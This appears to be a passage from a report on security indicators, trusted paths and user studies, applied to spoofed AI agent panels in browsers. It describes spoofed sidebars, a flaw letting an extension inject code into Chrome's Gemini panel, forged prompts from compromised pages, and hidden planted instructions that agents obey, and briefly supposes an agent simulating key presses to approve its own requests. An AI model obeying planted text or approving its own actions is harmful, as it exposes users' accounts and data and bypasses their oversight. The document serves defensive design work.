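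The exact percentages may not carry over to real attacks. Participants may have trusted the university not to send them anywhere dangerous. In an earlier study of criminals' fake antivirus pages, which Bravo-Lillo and colleagues cite for comparison, about 5 percent of the computers that displayed the fake scan ended up with the software installed. But criminals could use a more persuasive story than an unfamiliar game.

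None of the experiment's eleven conditions included an attention key, so it didn't measure how many people one would have protected. It shows what happens when an operating system gets people used to entering passwords without one. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues concluded that a trusted path is not enough, and that operating systems must also stop collecting login passwords through windows that others can imitate.

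### Bumpy: four months with an attention sequence

*Usability Testing a Malware-Resistant Input Mechanism* (Libonati, McCune and Reiter, 2011) reports an experiment with attention sequences in Bumpy, a system for typing secrets on a computer whose operating system an attacker may control. A small module that the hardware isolates from all other software receives each keystroke first. When the user types the attention sequence, @@, the module holds back the characters that follow, encrypts them for the website and passes only asterisks to the operating system. A separate device called the trusted monitor beeps and displays the name of the site that will receive the secret. The user should check this name before typing the secret.

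The researchers compared four versions:

- **Original** works as just described.
- **Challenge** adds two random digits to the monitor's display. The user must type them after @@, or the module discards the input.
- **No monitor** gives each site its own sequence, such as @ama@ for Amazon, so the user names the destination while typing.
- **Graphical** replaces @@ with a double-click that turns the password box from red to green.

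The participants were 85 students in a general course about computers and society at the University of North Carolina, only one of whom was majoring in computer science. Each used one version, or an ordinary password box, to reach the course website for about four months. They could win up to $150, with deductions for leaking their password to simulated malware. There were no attacks for the first 43 days. During the next 26 days, the researchers built an attack into about half of the login pages. The attacks continued for the final 38 days, but a warning now explained each mistake after the student logged in.

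Before the attacks began, the extra steps did not make logging in significantly less reliable. Between 89 and 95 percent of attempts succeeded with the Bumpy versions, compared with 88 percent with the ordinary box. Logins took longer with the extra steps, as the table shows. Its last three columns give the average share of a student's password that malware would have captured in one login.

| Version | Login time | Passive eavesdropping | Active attack | Active attack, after warnings |
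|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.2 seconds | 4% | 18% | 12% |
| Challenge | 11.5 seconds | 6% | 25% | 4% |
| No monitor | 6.3 seconds | 12% | 43% | 29% |
| Graphical | 8.6 seconds | 3% | 41% | 18% |
| Ordinary password box | 4.4 seconds | 100% | not tested | not tested |

In passive eavesdropping, malware records what the operating system receives without changing the screen. It captures the password only if the user forgets the attention sequence (or the double-click), so the low figures mean that students nearly always remembered. People can evidently learn this habit, but one lapse can be enough for a thief to steal a password. When Libonati and colleagues counted only each student's worst login during the attack phase, users of the original version lost an average of 28 percent of their password to passive eavesdropping.

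The active attacks altered the procedure. In one, the monitor didn't respond or the system reported a false error. Another made the monitor display the address of Duke University, a sports rival. The most instructive attack presented a password box with the attention sequence already filled in, which tempted students to skip typing it, the step that protected them. Students using the version without a monitor leaked 53 percent of their password on average, compared with 5 and 6 percent for Original and Challenge. This is probably because students using those versions expected a response from the monitor and noticed when none came. Typing a sequence therefore seems to protect people better when the genuine system visibly responds.

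Libonati and colleagues also concluded that indicators that require a response are safer than those people only have to look at. The evidence for this is promising but not strong. After the warnings, Challenge users leaked 4 percent of their password under active attack, the lowest figure of any version. This was significantly better than the version without a monitor, but the difference from Original could have been chance. Before the warnings, Challenge users had done slightly worse than Original users, and they leaked 43 percent when the monitor showed Duke's address. Copying two digits made them look at the monitor but didn't make them read the address next to the digits. After the warnings, leakage in that attack fell to 7 percent for Challenge, compared with 29 percent for Original.

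Conditions in the study were favourable in some ways. Students knew that attacks might come, could escape one by reloading the page, and faced them far more often than most computer users would. Real users would probably be less alert. But the monitor was only a small window on the course website, and a separate physical device might attract more attention. Of the 58 students who answered the final questionnaire, 62 percent said they would be happy to use the system on other sites.

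### What an attention key for an AI agent would prove

If a computer had an attention key for agents, pressing it would make the operating system switch to a protected desktop and open the agent there. A spoofed sidebar like the one SquareX built could not appear there, because a browser extension draws inside web pages and has no access to the protected desktop.

The user would then know that the operating system had opened the program assigned to the key, but not whether that program came from the right provider. A user who had installed a fake Claude app and assigned it to the key would see the fake open on the protected desktop, where it would look more trustworthy than before. To rule this out, the operating system would have to verify who made the program and which service it connects to, and display the result. The key would not show which model produced the answers.

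A key press could also show the agent that somebody was physically at the computer, though not who, as long as software can't fake the press. *At least Windows Vista*, a web page that reproduces Microsoft's policy descriptions, explains that Windows administrators can forbid programs from simulating Ctrl+Alt+Delete or allow it for services and accessibility tools. An agent key would need a similar restriction, because many agents operate a computer by generating clicks and key presses. Without it, a misbehaving agent, or malware posing as the user, could open the protected desktop and approve its own requests.

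The secure desktop is needed only for the few seconds it takes to log in, but an agent's task may last for hours while the user does other things. If the agent is paying a plumber's invoice in the background, a window may appear over the user's email with the question "Pay 480 euros to this account?" The user didn't ask for this window, so it could come from anyone.

An attention key could handle this if the agent never accepted approvals in ordinary windows. A notification would show only that a question was waiting, and the user would press the key to read and answer it. The conclusion of Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, applied to agents, is that every approval a genuine agent accepts in an ordinary window makes a fake request look more normal. Using the key would be less convenient, because a side panel sits next to the page under discussion and a protected desktop would hide that page. A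 sensible compromise might be to chat in the panel and use the protected desktop only for payments, passwords and new permissions.

Even then, the key verifies only where the question came from. The question may still not match the payment, since the agent may have obeyed hidden text in the invoice. The key also doesn't protect someone who instructs the agent from a chat service on another device.

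### Do today's assistant buttons qualify?

Many phones and laptops already have a button or key that opens an AI assistant. It would count as a secure attention key only if its signal went to the operating system alone, no other software could change what it opens, and the assistant appeared where other programs can't draw.

An ordinary hardware button can meet this standard. Windows tablets with suitable buttons accept power and volume-down pressed together in place of Ctrl+Alt+Delete, according to Microsoft's *How does Windows decide what instructions to provide for unlocking the PC?*. But assistant buttons are meant for quick access, and as of 2025 two common ones did not meet the standard. The Copilot key on Windows laptops sent a combination of ordinary key codes that other software could intercept and remap, and users could assign the key to a different app in the settings. Android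 handled its assistant shortcut within the system but let users choose which app the shortcut opened.

People should be able to pick their own agent, but a fake app can ask to be assigned to the button during installation, when the user already believes the app is genuine and will probably agree. A safer design would keep the button's signal within the operating system, require the user to confirm any new assignment on a protected screen, and show the verified name of the app's maker each time the assistant opens. The Bumpy results suggest that many people would not read that name unless the system gave them a reason to.

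## Can a window or browser panel prove who drew it?

A window's appearance can't prove who drew it, because any program that controls part of the screen can copy any picture there. Designers have therefore looked for signs a copy would lack, such as a place where other programs can't draw or a pattern they can't predict. Most people depend on these signs because they instruct agents in ordinary windows and side panels without first pressing an attention key.

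### Copying the web, then the browser

*Web Spoofing* (Balfanz, Felten and colleagues, 1996) showed how an attacker could create a "shadow copy" of the entire World Wide Web. Once a victim entered the copy, every page request went through the attacker's machine, which could record whatever the victim typed, including passwords and account numbers. Ye and colleagues later explained that the attack could forge many of the browser's signs but not the padlock. To make a padlock appear, the attacker needed a real encrypted connection to their own server, and that server's certificate might have exposed them.

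Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by copying the browser as well as the website. They first tried to draw over the real address bar, which didn't work. Hiding only some of the browser's bars set off a security alarm in one browser and left a noticeable gap in another. They succeeded by opening a window with no bars at all and filling the top with pictures of bars from real browsers. Browsers send every website their name and operating system, so the page could choose matching pictures. The fake buttons changed when the mouse passed over them. The researchers couldn't copy a few details, such as the browsing history in the list under the address bar, which the page couldn't read.

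In a picture-in-picture attack, now often called browser-in-the-browser, a web page draws a smaller, fake browser window inside itself while the browser's real bars stay visible. The attack suits fake logins because many real logins open in a small separate window. An imposter could use it when a user expects to connect an email account to an agent.

### The line of death

Browser developers called the boundary between the browser's own interface and the web page the line of death, as Eric Lawrence, who had worked on Internet Explorer, explained in *The Line of Death* (text/plain, 2017). The browser draws the strip above the line, which contains the address bar, and the page draws everything below it. The *Chrome Security FAQ*, from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, describes the same boundary and warns that no security indicator below it can be trustworthy. A page can draw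 a fake browser window, known as a picture-in-picture window, below the line. The fake can't cross the line, so a user can sometimes expose it by trying to drag it out of the page.

Even above the line, an attacker controls some of what the user sees, including the tab's icon and title and the site's domain name, which may closely resemble a bank's. The attacker can also persuade the user to drag a link into the address bar. The browser then displays the new address before it has loaded anything, and the attacker's page can change its appearance to match. Chromium doesn't count this as a spoof, arguing that the page doesn't control which address the user enters and that the trick would not deceive "a reasonable and prudent user". The first argument is weak if the page supplies the link.

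The browser sometimes needs more room than the top strip, for example to ask whether a site may use the camera. Chrome makes some of its boxes overlap the strip, because a page can't draw there. For a time, Chrome also drew a small arrow across the line between the strip and the page, but text/plain shows that some websites began drawing fake arrows, which Lawrence expected to fool most users. These sites faked the whole request because clicking "Block" on a real one stops a site from asking again, while a fake one can keep returning until the user clicks "Allow". The site triggers the real request only after that click. A picture-in-picture window can also include a fake top strip with fake boxes overlapping it.

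Lawrence once expected people to notice a fake window if its style didn't match their own computer's. In 2007, visitors from a large financial company showed him a printed screenshot of a picture-in-picture attack that nobody in their information security department had recognised. The outer window had the transparent style of Windows Vista, and the inner one had the blue style of Windows XP. He saw the mismatch immediately, but because the department had missed the attack, he concluded that customising a browser's appearance would not protect people.

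In full-screen mode, no line separates the browser's controls from the page, because the page controls every pixel. In Windows 8, Internet Explorer had a mode that hid its controls until the user made a particular gesture. A tester at Microsoft built a copy of PayPal's site that intercepted the gesture and displayed fake controls. Phones have a similar weakness because apps usually fill the screen. Lawrence concluded that virtually all mobile operating systems lacked trustworthy pixels, so any app could imitate another app or the system itself. An imposter could imitate an agent's app in the same way, because phone users recognise the app mainly by what it draws.

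### Borders that change at random

Ye and colleagues wanted to mark genuine browser windows in a way that a web page could not copy. A coloured border wasn't enough, because a page could draw a picture of a window with the right colour. They also rejected backgrounds and phrases chosen by the user, partly because these required effort to set up. Instead, they modified Mozilla, an open-source browser, to give its windows borders that changed unpredictably:

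1. The browser puts a thick border around every window. The border is orange if everything inside comes from the browser, as in a certificate window, and blue if any of it comes from a website.
2. The browser keeps a random bit, a value of 0 or 1, which web pages can't read. Each window checks the current value every half second.
3. The bit determines whether the borders look raised or sunken, so they all change together.
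4. A small reference window, which opens with the browser, displays the same pattern.

The user should trust a window's security information only if the border is orange and changes in step with the reference window. An attacker can draw an orange border on a page but has to guess the pattern of changes. The chance of guessing *n* random bits correctly is 1 in 2ⁿ, so if the user watches for five seconds, or ten bits, and notices every mismatch, a fake would succeed about once in 1,024 attempts. In the prototype, the genuine borders changed one after another over about a second, so users had to tolerate small differences, which would probably have helped an attacker.

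The researchers tested the design on 37 students, who received a short explanation and a three-page handout. The students then watched each window for five seconds and judged whether it was genuine. For comparison, one version had borders that didn't change and a reference window that showed the colour of whichever window was under the mouse.

| Version | Recognised a trusted window | Recognised an untrusted window |
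|---|---|---|
| Changing borders, no reference window | 70% | 87% |
| Changing borders with a reference window | 89% | 89% |
| Fixed borders, reference window follows the mouse | 81% | not tested |

The reference window made students significantly more accurate when the borders changed, but the advantage over the version with fixed borders could have been chance. Ye and colleagues had added the window only because some warnings froze the borders of all other windows. The study shows that people can learn to read the signal in a few minutes. But the students had been told exactly what to check and had no other task, so we can't tell whether people would look for the signal while reading email.

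Later browsers made the design harder to use. *Systematization and Project Roadmap* (2017), by the University of Virginia student project Line of Trust, points out that the borders and reference window would have to stay visible even in full-screen mode, and phone browsers run in something close to that mode most of the time. Agent panels would add another difficulty, because Ye and colleagues put borders only around whole windows. They feared that marking the parts inside a window would be intrusive and confusing. A side panel is one of those parts, so it would need its own border before users could distinguish it from a copy drawn in the page.

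### Labels on every window

An operating system can label the windows of all programs, including the browser. *On the Usability of Secure GUIs* (Filyanov, Nas and colleagues, 2013) describes several systems that do this. In the research systems EROS and Nitpicker, programs draw only inside their own windows, while a trusted part of the system adds coloured borders and reserves a strip of the screen to identify the program receiving the user's input. The strip is necessary because a program could draw a picture of another program's window, including its border, inside its own. If the user clicks on the picture, the strip still identifies the program that drew it.

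Qubes OS, a security-focused desktop operating system, runs groups of programs in separate virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. It colours the border of each window according to the virtual machine it comes from. If a user kept an agent in one virtual machine and online banking in another, a fake bank window drawn by the agent would have the wrong colour. But the colour identifies only the virtual machine, so a fake agent installed in the virtual machine meant for the real one would have the right colour.

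Filyanov and colleagues tested a reserved strip in a laboratory at Ruhr University Bochum. The 26 participants came from a group of 130 students who had received laptops with an experimental operating system, so they knew the basic idea. The test computer ran two separate compartments. One gave access to student records and had a green bar reading "PIN Entry secured!" The other was an ordinary Windows environment with a red bar reading "No PIN Entry!" The students used their own university cards and PINs, but the researchers did not record the PINs.

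One task was to download a transcript of grades, which required a PIN. Of the 22 students who were in the Windows compartment, 20 switched to the university one. Later, while the students were filling in a questionnaire on another laptop, the researchers secretly opened a fake copy of the university's program in the Windows compartment. The next task was to download proof of enrolment. Only 11 of the 22 students in the Windows compartment switched, and the other 11 typed their PIN into the fake program while the red bar displayed a warning not to.

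The bar may have contributed less to the good result in the first task than it appears. Eight of the 20 students who switched said they did so out of habit, and there was no comparison group without a bar. In the later task, students returned to find the program they needed already open, so they had no reason to think about which compartment to use. Several said they had chosen the wrong one by accident or had not noticed which one they were in. An agent's request for approval likewise appears on the screen ready to answer, so a label alone may be just as easy to miss. Filyanov and colleagues suggested testing a special key combination that people would press before entering sensitive data, which would combine the label with an attention key.

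### Who draws an agent's panel?

Agent panels look much alike, but the code inside them comes from different places. In Chrome's Gemini panel, the browser supplies the frame, and Chromium's *Glic web client API* describes the contents as a web client loaded into it ("Glic" is the project's name for the feature). Debian's copy of the source file *glic.mojom* shows that Chrome can copy the user's Google sign-in cookies into the frame so that the page inside logs in automatically.

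Other panels belong to extensions. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) compares seven products and identifies Anthropic's Claude for Chrome as an extension. *Site Isolation is Dead* (Lee, Keum and colleagues) examines two open-source browsers with agents. BrowserOS runs its agent as a built-in extension, while Vibe gives its panel a separate process within the browser.

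| Source of the panel | Example | What its position on the screen can show |
|---|---|---|
| The browser | Vibe | The browser opened its own panel |
| A website in the browser's frame | Gemini in Chrome | The browser opened the frame, but the contents came from elsewhere |
| An added extension | Claude for Chrome | An installed extension supplied the panel, which may or may not be the right one |
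| Code drawing inside a web page | A spoofed sidebar | Nothing about who is behind it |

A spoofed sidebar appears below the line of death, while a genuine panel sits beside the page in space that the page can't use. The two can look identical, but the Gemini panel opens from a button at the top of the window, where web pages can't draw. A user who always opens the panel with that button gets some of the benefit of an attention key. This helps only if the user ignores any panel that is already open, and malware that can alter the browser could still fake the result.

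Even when a user types into the genuine panel, the agent can also accept instructions from elsewhere. Lee and colleagues showed that a malicious website could exploit a browser flaw to take over the process displaying its page, then send the agent forged messages that it treated as the user's instructions. Both browsers and all seven extensions they tested were vulnerable because none properly checked where a prompt came from.

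### A genuine panel with an attacker's code inside

A Chrome flaw, CVE-2026-0628, let an extension put its own code into the real Gemini panel. Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported it to Google on October 23, 2025. Google reproduced the attack and released a fix in early January 2026.

The extension needed only a basic permission to change web traffic, which ad blockers use to stop unwanted requests. Chrome deliberately lets such an extension alter the Gemini website in an ordinary tab. But the panel loaded the same web address, and Chrome failed to stop the extension from altering the site there too. This mattered because Chrome gives the panel powers that an ordinary web page does not have.

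After the user clicked the Gemini button, the researchers' code could switch on the camera and microphone without the user's consent, read local files and take screenshots of websites. It could also display a phishing page in the panel. The panel's frame was genuine, so checking its position or opening it with the browser's own button would not have helped.

Palo Alto Networks sells a browser that competes with Chrome, but Google confirmed and fixed the flaw, which leaves little doubt about the finding. Unit 42 demonstrated the attack and reported no criminal use of it. The flaw shows why a trusted path must be hard to copy and must also protect its contents from tampering. Chrome kept web pages from imitating the frame but did not protect the contents from an extension.

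### What browser makers do and don't promise

Browser makers don't promise to protect users from malware on their own computers. Chromium's developers argue that a program running with the user's privileges can replace the browser's files, change its settings and read its data, so the browser can't offer a serious defence. Microsoft's *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't* says that local attacks on Edge don't qualify for Microsoft's rewards for reported bugs, and that the same concepts apply to all modern browsers.

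Malicious extensions are a less clear-cut case. According to Chromium's *Extensions Security FAQ*, an extension that reads passwords or emails with the user's permission is usually working as intended, because useful extensions such as password managers need that access. A malicious extension that someone installs normally is not a security bug in Chromium, but a website's ability to install one without consent would be. By this standard, a spoofed sidebar is probably not a browser flaw, since the extension only changes pages it has permission to change. The Gemini flaw was different because it gave the extension powers the user had never granted.

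The argument about malware applies equally to a browser with an agent, although the agent gives an attacker more to gain. The argument about extensions is weaker, because it depends on users being able to understand what they are agreeing to. Chrome shows users which websites an extension can read and change. The same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading or controlling another, has traditionally helped contain the damage from a bad page. An agent can cross this boundary because it works on several sites with the user's logins.

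An extension with permission to change only a recipe website could add hidden instructions to a recipe. An agent that read and obeyed them might then act in the user's email account, even though the permission request listed only the recipe site. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated a similar attack using a malicious website instead of an extension, which made OpenAI's Atlas browser in Agent Mode leak data from another site. They found that Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet also met the conditions for such an attack if the agent obeyed the planted text. An extension with access to every site could already read the user's email directly, so an agent adds the most risk when the extension has few permissions.

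Google has added protection against planted instructions. Google's *Chrome Security* describes both a separate model that checks the agent's actions without seeing untrusted content and limits on which sites the agent can use for a task.

For payments and new permissions, a browser could show the agent's request in a box that overlaps the top strip. Chrome already prevents extensions from reading or changing its internal pages, such as the settings, and could protect this box in the same way. The Gemini flaw suggests the browser would have to compose the whole request itself, because loading any part of it from a website could let an extension read or change it. A web page could still draw an imitation, but clicking "Approve" there would not authorise the agent to do anything. The genuine box would also have to avoid asking for passwords, so that users don't give away secrets in the imitation.

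## Do people notice security indicators?

People often overlook security indicators, and they are even less likely to notice when one is missing. Many who do look at them misunderstand them. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have tested padlocks, coloured address bars, company names and personal pictures, first on a few dozen people in laboratories and later on millions of Chrome users. These are passive indicators, which appear on the screen and depend on the user to look. Active warnings, which interrupt the user and require a response, seem to work better, although many people click through those too.

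### Looking for fake websites

In *Why Phishing Works* (2006), Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst showed 19 websites to 22 university students and staff and asked which were fake. Seven of the sites were real, nine were copies of actual phishing sites, and three were fakes the researchers built using more advanced tricks.

Participants judged an average of 11.6 sites correctly, compared with the 9.5 expected from random guessing. Age, education and hours spent at a computer made no significant difference, but the study had too few participants to detect anything other than a large effect.

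The most successful fake was a copy of Bank of the West's site at bankofthevvest.com, with two v's in place of the w. It fooled 20 of the 22 participants, including an account holder with expert knowledge of security. The next most successful was a PayPal page with a fake address bar and fake security indicators, which fooled 81 percent. This attack is the most similar to a fake agent panel because it imitated the browser as well as the website.

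People also rejected real sites. A genuine page from the broker E*Trade had a plain design for mobile phones and an address belonging to another company, and 77 percent called it a fake.

The researchers had told everyone to look for fakes, so people would probably do worse in everyday life. On the other hand, all the participants used Firefox on a Mac, while most of them normally used Windows, and the unfamiliar browser may have made its security indicators harder to find. The Mac's font also left no gap between the two v's.

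To test browser toolbars designed to expose phishing sites, Wu, Miller and Garfinkel had people use them while doing ordinary tasks. According to Dhamija and colleagues' summary, users gave information to fake sites 34 percent of the time, even when a toolbar had notified them of a problem.

### Bank customers and their own passwords

*The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people are more careful with their own money. The researchers recruited 67 customers of one bank around Harvard University. The bank showed each customer a picture they had chosen, just above the password box, and repeatedly told them not to log in without it.

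Some participants used their own accounts. Others played the role of a doctor with a test account, and half of these read an extra paragraph saying that the doctor cared about security. Everyone did simple errands, such as looking up a balance, that required them to log in several times. The researchers first let them log in normally, then made the login page look steadily more suspicious:

1. They removed the padlock and the "https" in the address bar.
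2. They also replaced the customer's picture with a notice that the bank was upgrading its "award winning" picture feature. The notice misspelled "maintenance".
3. They put a full-page warning in front of the login page, which advised people to close the site.

| What the participant saw | Entered the password, own account | Entered the password, playing a role |
|---|---|---|
| No padlock or "https" | 27 of 27 | 36 of 36 |
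| No personal picture | 23 of 25 | 35 of 35 |
| Full-page warning | 8 of 22 | 22 of 35 |

The totals shrink because the researchers dropped people whose behaviour they could not confirm. Three participants using their own accounts said they had entered their password after the warning, but the computer's records showed they had not. If the records were right, the warning was slightly more effective than the table suggests.

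People using their own accounts were significantly more careful than the role-players as a whole. Studies that rely on role-playing may therefore exaggerate how careless people are. But the difference appeared mainly at the warning page. Before that, only two people had refused to log in, and both said they did so because the picture was missing. The extra paragraph about security did not make role-players more careful.

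Several features of the study could have affected the results. Nine in ten participants were students, and they may have trusted a university laptop. Three people refused to take part because they worried about revealing their banking data, which would have removed some of the most cautious customers. The bank's own address stayed in the address bar throughout, so people who checked only that had no reason to stop. Because the clues always came in the same order, the study also can't show how well each would have worked alone.

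### A green address bar and a fake browser window

Browser makers tried a more conspicuous sign. A website's owner can get an ordinary certificate just by showing control of the address. For an extended validation certificate, the certificate authority also checks that a registered business owns the site. Internet Explorer 7 turned the address bar green for sites with these certificates and displayed more information about the owner.

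In *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks*, Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2007) tested the green bar on 27 people, mostly members of the public from the Seattle area. Participants first tried the real PayPal and Bank of the West sites, then judged whether 12 pages were genuine. One group had read part of the browser's help file about the green bar and phishing warnings. A second group saw the green bar without an explanation, and a control group never saw it.

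Some of the fake pages used the picture-in-picture attack described in the previous chapter. Participants could drag the fake window around inside the page, and clicking its padlock opened a fake certificate.

| Fake page | Participants who judged it genuine |
|---|---|
| Fake browser window inside the page | 63% |
| Lookalike address, no warning | 48% |
| Lookalike address, yellow "suspicious page" warning | 11% |
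| Page blocked by the browser, red address bar | 0% |

The green bar did not help people recognise the fake windows or the lookalike addresses. None of the people who saw the bar without an explanation reported using its colour to decide.

Only three people rejected every fake window. Two of them had tried a browser feature, such as right-clicking, that the researchers had not copied. The third distrusted all pop-up windows. Fake windows with the wrong colour scheme for the computer fooled just as many people, and most participants found the mismatch hard to see even after the researchers pointed it out.

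Reading the help file seems to have made people more trusting. Those who had read it were more likely to accept a confusing but genuine PayPal page, and more likely than the control group to accept the fake windows. Several had concluded that every phishing page would trigger a warning, so they took the lack of one as a sign of safety. The groups were small and the differences only just reached statistical significance, so the result needs confirmation. The help file also covered two features, so a lesson on the green bar alone might have had a different effect.

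### What do people think the icons mean?

In *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators* (2016), Felt, Reeder and colleagues asked 1,329 Chrome users about the icon beside a web address just after they had visited a page that displayed it. Almost everyone who saw the green padlock connected it with security, but only 21 percent of those who saw the blank-page icon, which Chrome then used for unencrypted sites, said it meant something was not secure. About 9 percent thought it had to do with the website's logo, and a few thought it meant the page was safe.

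These volunteers probably knew more than most people. They had installed a survey extension after reading about it on sites such as TechCrunch, and 90 percent were men.

Google's researchers then tested eight shapes in five colours on 1,000 people, and tested three of the resulting icons with various labels on another 6,462. They chose a green padlock with "Secure" for properly encrypted sites, and a red triangle with "Not secure" for sites with serious encryption errors. Unencrypted sites would get a plain circle and, eventually, the same "Not secure" label. *New Site Security Indicators In Chrome* announced that the icons would first appear in version 52 on Macs and version 53 elsewhere.

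The word "Secure" made people feel safer, which was partly a problem because an encrypted site can try to install malware as easily as any other. Only 15 percent of those shown the word with the green padlock thought the site might do so. Felt and colleagues did not test whether people would notice the new icons while doing something else.

### Chrome hides the company name from its users

By 2019, Chrome displayed the legal name of a company with an extended validation certificate beside the web address. In *The Web's Identity Crisis*, Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) hid the name from 1 percent of users of the standard version of Chrome and compared them with another 1 percent who still saw it. The comparison lasted two weeks in January and included millions of browser installations in each group.

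People behaved almost identically with and without the name. They submitted forms on about 43.5 percent of page visits in both groups. When Chrome offered to fill in a payment card, they accepted 55.5 percent of its suggestions with the name and 55.9 percent without it, a difference well within the range of chance. They were no more likely to leave the page or close the tab without the name.

People did open the box of information about the site more often when they could see the name, on 0.25 percent of page visits compared with 0.02 percent when they couldn't. But they rarely did anything in the box, so many of these clicks may have been accidental. One of the 20 most popular sites also received fewer visits per user without the name, though the researchers could not adjust this figure for how much each person browsed.

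This experiment is the strongest evidence that people ignore a missing indicator, because the participants were using their own accounts and didn't know they were being tested. However, every site was genuine, so those who carried on made the right decision. The experiment doesn't show how many would have given a password to a criminal. A missing name might have made some people suspicious if the address had also looked wrong.

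Thompson and colleagues studied those more suspicious cases by surveying 1,242 people in the United States and Britain. They showed people a familiar login page and varied the country code beside the company's name, so that PayPal, for example, appeared to be registered in Russia. The code did not significantly affect how comfortable people felt about logging in, and at most 8 percent of any group noticed anything odd about it.

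In another survey, 1,180 Americans saw a Google login page at accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com, an address controlled by the owner of tinyurl.com. The researchers tried seven ways of displaying the address, six of them designed to draw attention to its last part. When participants were asked to identify the website, 85 percent answered Google and only 13 percent based their answer on the address. None of the designs made people significantly less comfortable about logging in.

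Apple's Safari had already dropped the company name before this research appeared, and Chrome has since removed it from the address bar as well.

### Why Chrome removed the padlock

The padlock lasted longer, even though criminals could easily get one. *It builds trust with the customers* (von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, 2022) describes a survey of 1,880 American Chrome users that Google ran before deciding what to do with the padlock. Each person saw a picture of an unfamiliar online shop with the padlock, a "tune" icon that resembles a pair of sliders, or no icon. They rated the shop and explained their answer.

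When shown the padlock, 74 percent said they would probably continue with their order. That fell to 53 percent with the tune icon and 50 percent with no icon. Most of the drop came from the roughly one in four who mentioned that the padlock was missing. Among people who didn't mention the padlock, 63 percent would have continued with it and 61 percent with no icon.

Most survey participants knew that the padlock meant a secure connection but wrongly thought it meant other things too. Google later reported that only 11 percent had understood its precise meaning, but that figure covers only those who chose a secure connection and nothing else. Another 59 percent chose that meaning and added others, such as protection of their privacy. The remaining 30 percent did not choose the correct meaning.

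Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) announced that Chrome would replace the padlock with the tune icon. Google wanted people to treat encryption as normal because it had become so common, and hoped the new icon would make a site's settings easier to find. Thurrott reported that the change would reach desktop computers and Android phones in early September, and quoted Google as saying that even the FBI had to tell people a padlock didn't make a website safe.

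Survey participants saw a picture of a legitimate shop and were asked to think about trust, so their answers can't show how people behave when they are busy shopping. The answers do suggest that removing a familiar sign has a drawback, since people who relied on the padlock became wary of a legitimate shop.

### Four causes of failure

An indicator can fail because people don't look at it, don't know what it means, don't notice its absence, or trust the page more than the browser. Each problem needs a different remedy.

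Five of the 22 participants in Dhamija and colleagues' study never looked at the browser's own bars, and these five had the lowest scores. One of them said of the address bar, "I never look at the letters and numbers up there". A clearer icon in those bars would not have helped them, but one beside the password box might have.

Others look at the indicators but can't interpret them. One person who examined the tinyurl.com address felt "very comfortable" because they thought it looked the way a Google address should. Training can help, but Jackson and colleagues' results show that explaining one feature can create false confidence in another.

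People who know what a security indicator means may still not notice when it is missing. Three of the bank customers mentioned the padlock or "https" when they later explained their reactions to other clues, yet every customer had logged in without these indicators. An absence is harder to notice because nothing on the screen draws attention to it. Even in Google's padlock survey, where people had time to inspect the shop, 44 percent mentioned the padlock when it was present, but only about a quarter mentioned its absence.

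Finally, people find the page itself more convincing than the browser's security indicators. Two participants in the 2006 study took the animated bear on a fake Bank of the West site as evidence that the site was real, one because it "would take a lot of effort to copy". Others clicked a security company's logo on the fake page and saw a genuine certificate report for the real bank's address. Some considered a padlock drawn in the page more important than one drawn by the browser. Attackers control everything in the page, so they can supply the evidence these people look for.

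### Do warnings that interrupt people work better?

The best evidence here for active warnings comes from the bank customers using their own accounts. Of these, 14 of 22 stopped at the full-page warning, while only 2 of 25 had stopped when their picture disappeared. The earlier clues may have made them more suspicious by then, and anyone who clicked through the warning had to retype their username. The interruption probably mattered, given the size of the gap, but the experiment can't show how much.

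Jackson and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Nobody accepted the page the browser blocked, and the few people who accepted a page with a yellow warning had not noticed the warning. The comparison between lookalike addresses with and without warnings is also imperfect, because those with warnings imitated PayPal and those without imitated Bank of the West.

Thompson and colleagues recommended that browsers focus on active warnings for sites whose identity looks suspicious, such as those with addresses that closely resemble a popular site's. They cited earlier work in which redesigned warnings about encryption errors persuaded more people to turn back. They also noted that people clicked through browser warnings less often in everyday use than in laboratory studies, so small experiments may underestimate how effective warnings can be.

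A warning that interrupts users can still fail if it looks routine. At the end of the 2006 study, Dhamija and colleagues showed participants a warning that the browser couldn't verify a site's certificate. Fifteen of the 22 clicked "OK" without reading it, and only one could correctly explain his choice. "OK" was already selected, whereas the warning page in the bank study recommended leaving.

Warnings also work only when software detects the danger. When it doesn't, a fake may look safer than it would have in a browser without warnings, as happened with the people who read the help file. In the padlock survey, 6 percent of participants mentioned the lack of a warning when explaining how they had judged the shop. A passive indicator avoids this problem in principle, because the genuine site can display it without anyone detecting the fake, but the user then has to detect the fake.

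### Which findings apply to AI agents?

All of these experiments used websites, so we can't use their percentages to estimate how many people would trust a fake agent. Even for websites, laboratory results are a poor guide to how many people become victims, because that also depends on how often people encounter fake sites. *You've Been Warned*, a paper on browser phishing warnings, cites a 2007 estimate that roughly 0.4 percent of the population fell for phishing each year.

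The findings about missing indicators probably carry over to AI agents. Suppose a browser drew a coloured edge around its genuine agent panel. Someone paying an invoice would concentrate on the invoice, as the bank customers concentrated on their errands, and would have little reason to notice that an imposter's panel lacked the edge. Students in the earlier experiment typed their PINs beneath a red warning bar, which suggests that even a visible warning might not be enough.

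A verified company name beside the agent would have the same weakness as the names in Chrome's address bar, and users would also have to know which name to expect. Thompson and colleagues cite mint.com, a personal finance site whose certificate named its owner, Intuit. Many agents run on another company's model or inside another company's app, so several names could be legitimate.

People's trust in page content could be a bigger problem with agents. The animated bear was only a decoration, but a spoofed panel that relays questions to a real AI model gives useful answers. Each good answer is likely to make the panel more convincing, even though it doesn't show who runs the panel.

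It is less clear whether familiarity with an agent would protect people. A bank's login page looks much the same every day, and customers spend only a few seconds there. Someone may spend hours with an agent and expect it to remember earlier work, so they might notice an imposter if it forgot a project or asked for a file it should already have. They might also dismiss this as an ordinary fault. In the bank study, participants readily accepted an "upgrade" notice as the reason a familiar feature had disappeared.

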